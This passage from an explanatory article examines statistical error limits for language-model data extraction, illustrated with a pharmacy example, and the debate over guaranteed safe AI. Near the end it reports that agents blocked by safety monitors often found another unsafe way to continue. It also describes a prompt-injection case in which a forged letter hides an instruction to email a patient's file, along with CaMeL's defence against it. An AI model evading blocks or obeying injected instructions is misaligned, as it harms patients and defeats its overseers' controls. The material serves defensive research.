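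Only the guarantee in the last row correctly treats fields on the same receipt as related. It limits the average error rate per receipt, which can differ from the error rate over all fields. It accepted nothing in 19 of the 40 splits, and Gurram calls it near-vacuous at this sample size.

He also found that the average guarantee breaks when a flexible confidence score is trained on the same receipts used to choose its threshold. In a test of this on an earlier set of about half as many fields, the software accepted 41.6% of the fields, but 12.7% of those were wrong, and the error rate exceeded the target in 95% of the splits. The score had partly memorised the errors in those receipts, which made errors look rarer than they were. When he used separate receipts for training and for choosing the threshold, the software accepted 26.6% of the fields, with an error rate of 9.2%.

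Scores with few distinct values cause another problem, because a threshold has to accept or reject all fields with the same score together. When one component of Gurram's score was missing by mistake, the smallest group the software could accept contained 245 fields, 11.4% of them wrong. No threshold could meet the 10% target, even though some of those fields might have been safe to accept.

### Where the assumptions fail

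All these methods assume that new cases resemble the calibration cases. A pharmacy that calibrates on typed letters from one hospital has no guarantee for handwritten letters from another. Kotte tested this by calibrating a threshold to a target of 10% on one dataset and using it on another. The threshold missed the target in 14 of 16 tests. The changes were severe, since the models were wrong on 40% to 84% of the new material. A smaller change, such as a hospital moving the logo on its letters, would probably cause less trouble.

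Jin and colleagues consider new layouts a mild limitation because banks process the same forms repeatedly and the method gives unfamiliar pages a lower score, which should send many new forms to a person. The design is reasonable, but the statistical guarantee doesn't apply to a form unlike any in the calibration set.

A provider can also update a model without changing its name. The model's scores and errors on the same letters may then change, so the old threshold is no longer supported. None of these studies measured the effect of such an update, but Gurram compared different models on the same kind of receipts. With 90% confidence, the software could accept 17.1% of Claude Sonnet 5's fields but at most 0.5% of those from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 or from Qwen2.5-14B, an open model. The smaller models had only about half as many receipts for calibration, which explains some of the difference.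 A team can reduce the risk from updates by paying for a fixed model version, and can rerun its labelled letters after every change to the model, the prompt or the text-recognition software.

#### Rare but critical fields

An overall error rate can meet its target even when a small, important group of fields has a much higher error rate. Shrestha and Kim had GPT-4.1 extract entries from 1,000 US drug labels, and a second model judged that 97.7% of the 110,664 entries were fully supported by the label. With one threshold for all sections and a target error rate of 5%, the software could accept every entry. In the section on use in children, 25.7% of entries failed the check, but they barely affected the total because the section made up only 1.8% of all entries. With separate thresholds for each section, the software rejected every entry on use in children and 59.8% of those on drug interactions.

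Suppose 2% of letters mention a drug allergy and the model misses every one. The allergy field is then wrong in only 2% of letters, which meets a 5% error target, but it is useless for every patient it is supposed to protect.

To support the claim that the model misses at most 1% of allergies, the pharmacy needs to test it on about 300 letters that mention one, and the model must miss none. Finding that many would mean reading about 15,000 random letters. The pharmacy can save work by using its own files to look up patients with known allergies. Searching the model's output for these letters wouldn't work, because the search would leave out any allergies the model had missed.

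#### Errors in the answers used for checking

The bounds limit disagreement with the reference answers, which may themselves be wrong. If reviewers notice only a share c of the model's errors, an audit that finds none supports this limit:

true error rate ≤ 3 / (n × c)

If reviewers catch 80% of errors (c = 80%), the pharmacy needs to check about 37,500 fields instead of 30,000 to support an error rate limit of 1 in 10,000. This assumes that reviewers miss errors at random. If a confusing layout misleads every reviewer in the same way as the model, c is zero for that kind of error, and checking more fields won't reveal it.

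Wrong reference answers can also make a system look worse than it is. Three people who didn't know the automatic labels rechecked 149 of the fields that Gurram's system had accepted. They found two errors, or 1.3% (95% confidence interval up to 4.8%), although the automatic labels had put the error rate near 10%. Gurram reports that 21% of the supposed errors on receipts were correct values. That alone would lower the rate only from 9.6% to 7.6%, so either label mistakes must have been much more common among accepted fields, or the 149 fields weren't typical. The first is plausible because a wrong label can make a confident, correct answer count as an error.

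#### Authors who adapt

Sellers who keep changing their pages to mislead price-comparison software deliberately break the assumption. Kotte argues that no method can guarantee a limit on the error rate under such conditions if it accepts any values and learns the correct answers only for those. A monitor that received the correct answer for every case, including rejected ones, never missed the target in 16 tests. Where the target was achievable, it still accepted 65% to 97% of cases. But a pharmacy that learned the correct answer for every field would already have done most of the work that extraction was meant to save. And if the answers arrive only after the decision, a seller who changes a page overnight can still get a false price accepted.

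### Repairs and their costs

If the mix of documents changes, a team can give more weight to calibration cases of the types that have become more common. Suppose the pharmacy calibrated on 800 typed letters, with an error rate of 1%, and 200 handwritten ones, with an error rate of 6%. The overall rate is 2%. If half of next month's letters are handwritten, each handwritten calibration letter gets a weight of 2.5 and each typed one 0.625, and the expected rate rises to 3.5%.

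Unequal weights reduce precision. These 1,000 letters have an effective sample size of only 640, by the usual formula of the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Reweighting also assumes that the error rate within each type stays the same, and it can't correct for a type that is missing from the calibration set. In practice, the team has to estimate the new mix, and a wrong estimate produces a wrong limit.

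Setting a separate error limit for each field keeps a combined rate from hiding errors in rare fields, but it requires much more data. For 95% confidence that the error rate across all fields together is below 1%, 300 checks without an error are enough. To be equally confident that each of 20 fields is below 1%, the pharmacy needs about 600 error-free checks per field, or 12,000 in total.

Grouping can also increase the number of accepted fields. Gurram grouped receipt fields by how clearly the software could locate their values and gave each group its own threshold. At 90% confidence, treating fields as independent, this raised the accepted share from 9.1% to 17.1%, because fields that were easy to locate no longer had to meet a threshold set partly by difficult ones. On a collection of forms where the model was right more often, grouping lowered the accepted share from 28.0% to 14.9%. With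 Haiku and Qwen, grouping gave no clear advantage even on the receipts.

The pharmacy can also check a random sample of fields every week, including fields the software accepted. Jin and colleagues point out that financial institutions already have to do such checks, so the labels cost them little extra. Software can then use recent results to adjust the threshold. In one of Kotte's tests, where the material changed gradually, this reduced the number of set-ups above the target error rate from 15 of 25 to one. However, the formula in his paper lowers the acceptance threshold after errors, so the software would accept more fields. Unless his code differs from the formula, that result is hard to trust. In the 16 transfers to new datasets, adjusting the threshold failed as often as leaving it alone.

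Weekly checks detect a problem only after some wrong values have entered the database, and rare errors can take a long time to find. Suppose a model update raises the error rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. If the pharmacy checks 100 fields a week, it has about a 10% chance of finding an error each week and would need seven weeks for an even chance of finding at least one. Checking 1,000 fields raises the weekly chance to 63% but takes a reviewer about five and a half hours. Even then, a single error wouldn't prove that the error rate had changed, because the pharmacy would find one in about 10% of weeks at the old rate.

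## What can a proof still promise when its input facts may be wrong?

The pharmacy's engineers can prove that releasing a drug is safe if certain facts about Mrs Hale are true. A limit on how often those facts are false then becomes a limit on how often the guarantee fails. Suppose the proof uses k facts, each false with probability at most ε. As with the fields in a record, the chance that at least one is false is at most the sum of these probabilities, kε. Whenever all of them are true, the theorem applies, so:

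P(safe) ≥ 1 − kε

With invented rates, releasing amoxicillin to Mrs Hale might depend on these four facts:

| Fact | Chance that it is false |
|---|---|
| The letter is about this Mrs Hale | 0.1% |
| The prescribed drug is amoxicillin | 0.2% |
| The allergy list includes everything she is allergic to | 2.0% |
| Her eGFR is high enough for the full dose | 0.7% |
| At least one of the four is false | at most 3.0% |

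The release is therefore safe with probability at least 97%. Even if the software never got the other three facts wrong, the guarantee would rise only to 98%, because some allergy lists are incomplete. The error rates behind these figures must include mistakes in the letters themselves, but an audit that compares records with letters measures only reading errors.

The true risk may be much lower than 3%. A missing allergy is dangerous only if it is to the prescribed drug. If that is true for one in 20 patients with an incomplete list, the 2% falls to 0.1%. But the engineers can use the lower number only if they have evidence about the patients whose records omit allergies.

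The number k has to include every fact that influenced the decision. Suppose a purchasing agent reads the prices of 20 suppliers and buys from the cheapest, and it has a 1% chance of misreading each price as far too low. There is an 18% chance that it misreads at least one price this way and therefore buys from a supplier whose price it misread. The formula gives a limit of 20% if k counts all 20 prices, but only 1% if k counts just the winning price.

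### Thousands of decisions

If an agent takes n decisions and each needs k new facts, the guarantee that all of them are safe falls to 1 − nkε. For 10,000 decisions with three facts each, the limits are:

| ε | One decision is safe | Average number of decisions with a false fact | All 10,000 are safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | at least 97% | at most 300 | no guarantee |
| 1 in 10,000 | at least 99.97% | at most 3 | no guarantee |
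| 1 in 1,000,000 | at least 99.9997% | at most 0.03 | at least 97% |

The formula (1 − ε)ⁿ from Dalrymple and colleagues gives a slightly better result, but it requires the chance of an error to stay below ε at every step, whatever happened in earlier steps. For these 30,000 facts, with ε at 1 in 10,000, it gives a 5% chance that all are true.

To be 99% sure that none of the 10,000 decisions uses a false fact, the pharmacy would need an ε of 1 in 3 million. To confirm that, an audit would have to check about 9 million fields without finding an error, which would take one reviewer roughly 25 years at 20 seconds per field. Limiting the average number of bad decisions is much more realistic. With an ε of 1 in 10,000, the pharmacy could promise an average of no more than three bad decisions per 10,000.

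Reusing facts helps a little. If the 10,000 decisions concern 2,000 patients whose allergy lists don't change, the agent relies on 2,000 lists instead of 10,000, which reduces the total number of facts from 30,000 to 22,000. But one incomplete list can then affect all five of a patient's prescriptions.

### Proving safety for every candidate value

Engineers can make a proof less dependent on any single value by showing that an action is safe for every value in a set. If the set misses the true value with probability at most α, the action is safe with probability at least 1 − α. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a similar approach to human behaviour, in which the world model lists a set of possible behaviours for each person and the verifier checks the specification against all of them.

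Suppose the pharmacy requires a lower dose of amoxicillin when a patient's eGFR is below 30. In the earlier conformal prediction example, the software returned the set {52, 68} for Mrs Hale. The full dose is allowed at both values, so nobody has to find out which one is right. If the set were {25, 52}, the software would have to hold the prescription or choose the lower dose, which might not cure her infection.

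The number of prescriptions held depends on how often a set includes values on both sides of a limit. If 15% of letters produce more than one candidate, and a fifth of those sets include values both above and below 30, the pharmacy holds 3% of its prescriptions. With 500 prescriptions a day, that is 15, compared with 75 if it required a single value. A stricter α makes the sets larger, so the pharmacy holds more prescriptions.

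Checking every combination of candidate values can also take a lot of computation. Three fields with two candidates each give eight combinations, but 20 such fields give more than a million. For a rule like the one on eGFR, checking the lowest value is enough. The chances of missing a true value still add up across fields, so the guaranteed probability that all k sets contain their true values is at least 1 − kα.

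This method doesn't help when the allergy field is blank. The letter doesn't rule out any allergy, so the set has to include every drug class, and no drug is safe in every case.

### Letting null block an action

*Safeguarding Mobile GUI Agent via Logic-based Action Verification* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes VeriSafe Agent, a program that checks an AI agent's actions in a phone app before the agent takes them. In one example, the agent is told to reserve a table at a restaurant before 7 pm, or do nothing if no table is available. A language model translates the instruction into logical rules. Until the app shows whether a table is available, VeriSafe Agent treats every condition about availability as false, including the condition that no table is available, so a missing value is not grounds for making the reservation or for concluding that the restaurant is full.

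The pharmacy could use the same convention, but its effect would depend on how the engineers wrote the rule:

| Rule | Result if the allergy field is null |
|---|---|
| Release the drug only if the record establishes that the patient isn't allergic to it | holds the drug |
| Hold the drug only if the record establishes that the patient is allergic to it | releases the drug |

Both rules give the same result when the record contains the answer, but when the field is null, only the rule that requires evidence of safety protects Mrs Hale.

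Under that rule, an omission that leaves the field null causes a delay instead of a dangerous release. If the model returns null for 3% of patients with a stated allergy and a false entry for another 0.2%, only the 0.2% counts against the guarantee. False entries include an invented "none" and a list that leaves out one of several allergies.

In return, the pharmacy has to hold prescriptions for patients who could safely take the drug. Suppose 60% of letters don't mention allergies, and the pharmacy's own files show whether the patient has any in nine out of ten of those cases. The pharmacy would still hold 6% of prescriptions, or 30 a day. At ten minutes per phone call, that is five hours of work a day. The engineers would also have to add any errors in the files to the sum.

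### Storing what the letter says

A database can store "Mrs Hale's eGFR is 52" or "the letter of 3 May gives her eGFR as 52". The statement about the letter remains true even if the consultant swapped two digits, and anyone can check it by opening the letter. To act on it, the software needs another rule:

says(letter, eGFR = 52) and reliable(letter, eGFR) ⇒ eGFR = 52

Reading errors can be counted separately from mistakes in the source. If the model misreads 0.5% of the values and 2% of letters give a wrong number, the total error is at most 2.5%. A model that read every value correctly would still leave an error of 2%, so the pharmacy would gain more by getting results directly from the laboratory.

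Storing the source also keeps conflicting documents from creating a contradiction. Suppose the laboratory reports 25 for the same blood test and the software stores both numbers as facts about Mrs Hale. In standard logic, any statement follows from a contradiction, so a proof checker could accept a proof that amoxicillin is safe for her and another that it isn't. If the software instead stores which document gave each number, both records can be true.

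The engineers could then prove that the software never releases a drug that one of its stored documents rules out. The extracted facts this theorem depends on are all about the documents. But the theorem wouldn't protect Mrs Hale if no document mentioned her reaction to penicillin.

Conflicts between documents also cause delays. If 4% of patients have conflicting eGFR values, the pharmacy has to hold as many as 20 prescriptions a day until someone calls the laboratory. It could avoid most of these calls with a rule that laboratory reports always take priority, but then the guarantee would depend on that rule being right.

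### Asking before an irreversible step

VeriSafe Agent is stricter about actions that the user can't undo. If an ordinary step breaks a condition, the agent gets a warning but can repeat the step and continue. Before a critical step, such as making the reservation, every condition must hold, and repeating the step doesn't override the block. However, the agent itself labels which steps are critical, so a payment it fails to label gets only the weaker check. A pharmacy could avoid this weakness by writing its own fixed list of irreversible actions.

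Asking a person helps most when the answer comes from new evidence. Rereading the letter may reveal a misread eGFR, but not a penicillin reaction that the consultant didn't know about. Mrs Hale might remember it. If patients mention 95% of the allergies missing from their records, the 2% risk of an incomplete list falls to 0.1%, and the guarantee for the release rises from 97% to 98.9%.

At two minutes per patient, asking everyone would take nearly 17 hours of staff time a day. Asking only the 40 patients a day who were getting a penicillin for the first time would take 80 minutes, but the other patients would still face the higher risk.

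Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) describes a related design, in which an advanced controller runs the system as long as a simpler, trusted controller could still bring it back to safety. Engineers then need to verify only that the system can recover from the next few steps. Similarly, the pharmacy could prepare the amoxicillin first and ask Mrs Hale at the counter, since staff can still put the box back on the shelf. Staff must always ask, because anomaly checks would probably miss a false "none".

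### The dispute over input accuracy

Critics of guaranteed safe AI doubt that anyone can get facts about the physical world that are accurate enough for a strong proof. The definition by Dalrymple and colleagues doesn't require certainty. It allows a single world model, a set of models or a probability distribution over models. The verifier can return a proof, a limit on the probability of failure, or an estimate that becomes more accurate with more computation.

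They also argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes those assumptions explicit. If nobody can model the world accurately enough to ensure that a system meets a specification, they think that probably no other method can ensure it either. That is a reasonable argument about guarantees, but people can reduce risk without a guarantee. A pharmacist who asks every patient about allergies prevents some harm without a formal model.

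Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that proofs will cover only simplified models of the world, and that strong proofs would also need detailed data about the world's initial state. In a passage that Ammann's reply quotes, he writes that engineers had verified the Perseverance Mars lander's onboard software, but that no proof covered the landing itself or even a defective transistor in the computer.

Ammann replies that a claim can be accurate without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees may be enough to prove that a machine is safe, and it doesn't require complete data about the machine's initial state. She applies the same idea to viruses. Researchers could check whether any of a virus's proteins would help it enter a human cell, and reject the virus if so, without simulating a whole human body. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies.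 Using a cautious set of eGFR values has the same drawback, because it puts some safe prescriptions on hold.

She accepts that the approach isn't promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open for a formal definition of safety, and that it is less suited to problems that depend on what individual people do. Her examples of suitable uses include electrical grids and supply chains.

Dalrymple's group offered Zac Hatfield-Dodds co-authorship of their paper, but he is not convinced by their approach. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he says that one of the proposals about DNA would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Replying to Ammann, he complains that supporters cite well-understood, closed systems to show that the approach is feasible, but cite the dangers of advanced AI to show that it is important. He also rejects the claim that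 engineers can find limits that are both certain to hold and narrow enough to be useful. He likes the idea of monitoring a system while it runs, but says this would be pointless if there were a real guarantee. That last objection is weaker, because the guarantee depends on the world model and a monitor can detect when the model is wrong.

Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, answers the DNA objection with a design that needs fewer facts. A biosafety board would approve a list of safe sequences, and a DNA-synthesis machine would make only those. The proof would have to show only that the machine follows the list, not predict what a sequence does in the body. But the machine would refuse every new sequence until the board approved it, and the proof would not catch the board's mistakes.

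For extracted facts, the critics seem right that strong guarantees are out of reach for now. Ammann's reply works best when physics or an instrument's design limits the error. For example, a manufacturer may be able to show that a working thermometer is accurate to within half a degree. A language model reading a letter has no such limit, because it could return any value. To be certain of covering the correct value, a proof would have to hold for every possible value, and that requirement would block almost every action.

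A statistical limit is still possible if future letters resemble the audited ones. Dalrymple and colleagues would count this as a guarantee, but Dickson wants something much closer to certainty, so part of the dispute is about what "guarantee" means. Ammann later emphasizes assumptions, which brings her somewhat closer to the critics, but she lists health records as an application, and many of the facts in them come from text that people wrote.

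### What existing systems verify

Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safety rules for AI agents. They conclude that no system yet gives a formal safety guarantee for an agent's whole task. In the three stages of their framework, software or people write a safety rule, check the agent's plan against it and stop violations. The framework pairs each planned action with a description of the world before that action, but has no separate stage for checking whether the description is true.

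The safety rule may be wrong too. On one benchmark in the review, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into PDDL, the planning language from the insulin example, had the right meaning. A wrong rule can affect every decision, so its probability δ has to be subtracted as well:

P(all n decisions are safe) ≥ 1 − δ − nkε

If software used such translations without review, δ would be at least 65%, and the guarantee would be nearly worthless even with perfect extraction. People can reduce δ by checking the rules once before the system uses them, as the psychologists did for the mental-health guardrail, but a single check can't cover the facts because new ones arrive with every letter.

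Blocking actions can also stop an agent from doing useful work. In one study of agents that handle customer transactions, software blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When blocked, they often found another unsafe way to continue. In a study of household agents, monitoring reduced unsafe actions by about 65%, but such monitors offer guarantees only for single steps or short sequences.

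Dantas and colleagues rate their certainty as very low for seven of their review's nine main findings, most of which come from one or two studies. When they repeated their search in September 2026, they found ten eligible studies they had missed in May. Their conclusion that no system gives a full guarantee is therefore provisional.

VeriSafe Agent had better results. Lee and colleagues tested it on 300 instructions for 18 phone apps, half of them deliberately mismatched with the agent's actions. It wrongly flagged 2.7% of the correct runs and missed one of the 150 wrong ones (0.7%). With a sample of that size, the true miss rate could plausibly be as high as about 3%. These figures come from the better of two versions, which already had a list of conditions likely to be relevant to each instruction.

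Its checks also helped the agent complete more tasks. Of 25 difficult tasks, the agent completed 10 without help and 23 with feedback from the better version. The feedback listed exactly which conditions the agent still had to meet. This may explain part of the difference from the customer-transaction agents, but the two studies used different tasks.

VeriSafe Agent mostly avoids relying on extracted facts. App developers write a few lines of code that report the app's state directly, so no language model has to read the screen. Lee and colleagues considered having a model define the states automatically, but warned that its mistakes could make the system unreliable. They didn't have the commercial apps' source code, so people labelled the screens by hand for the test. The 0.7% therefore doesn't include errors a model would make reading a screen. A pharmacy can't do the same with hospital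 letters unless hospitals start sending the information as structured data.

CaMeL, a 2025 design from researchers at Google and elsewhere, is meant for agents that read text from people they can't trust. One language model turns the user's request into a program without seeing that text. A second model extracts values from the text but can't take actions. The software that runs the program tracks where each value came from and checks security rules before sending anything or changing a file.

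If a forged hospital letter contains a hidden instruction to email Mrs Hale's file to a stranger, the model that reads the letter can't send email, and a CaMeL rule could forbid the program from using an address that came from a letter. But if the model misreads her eGFR of 25 as 52 in a genuine letter, a rule that allows the pharmacy to use kidney values from hospital letters would accept the wrong number, and the software would release the full dose.
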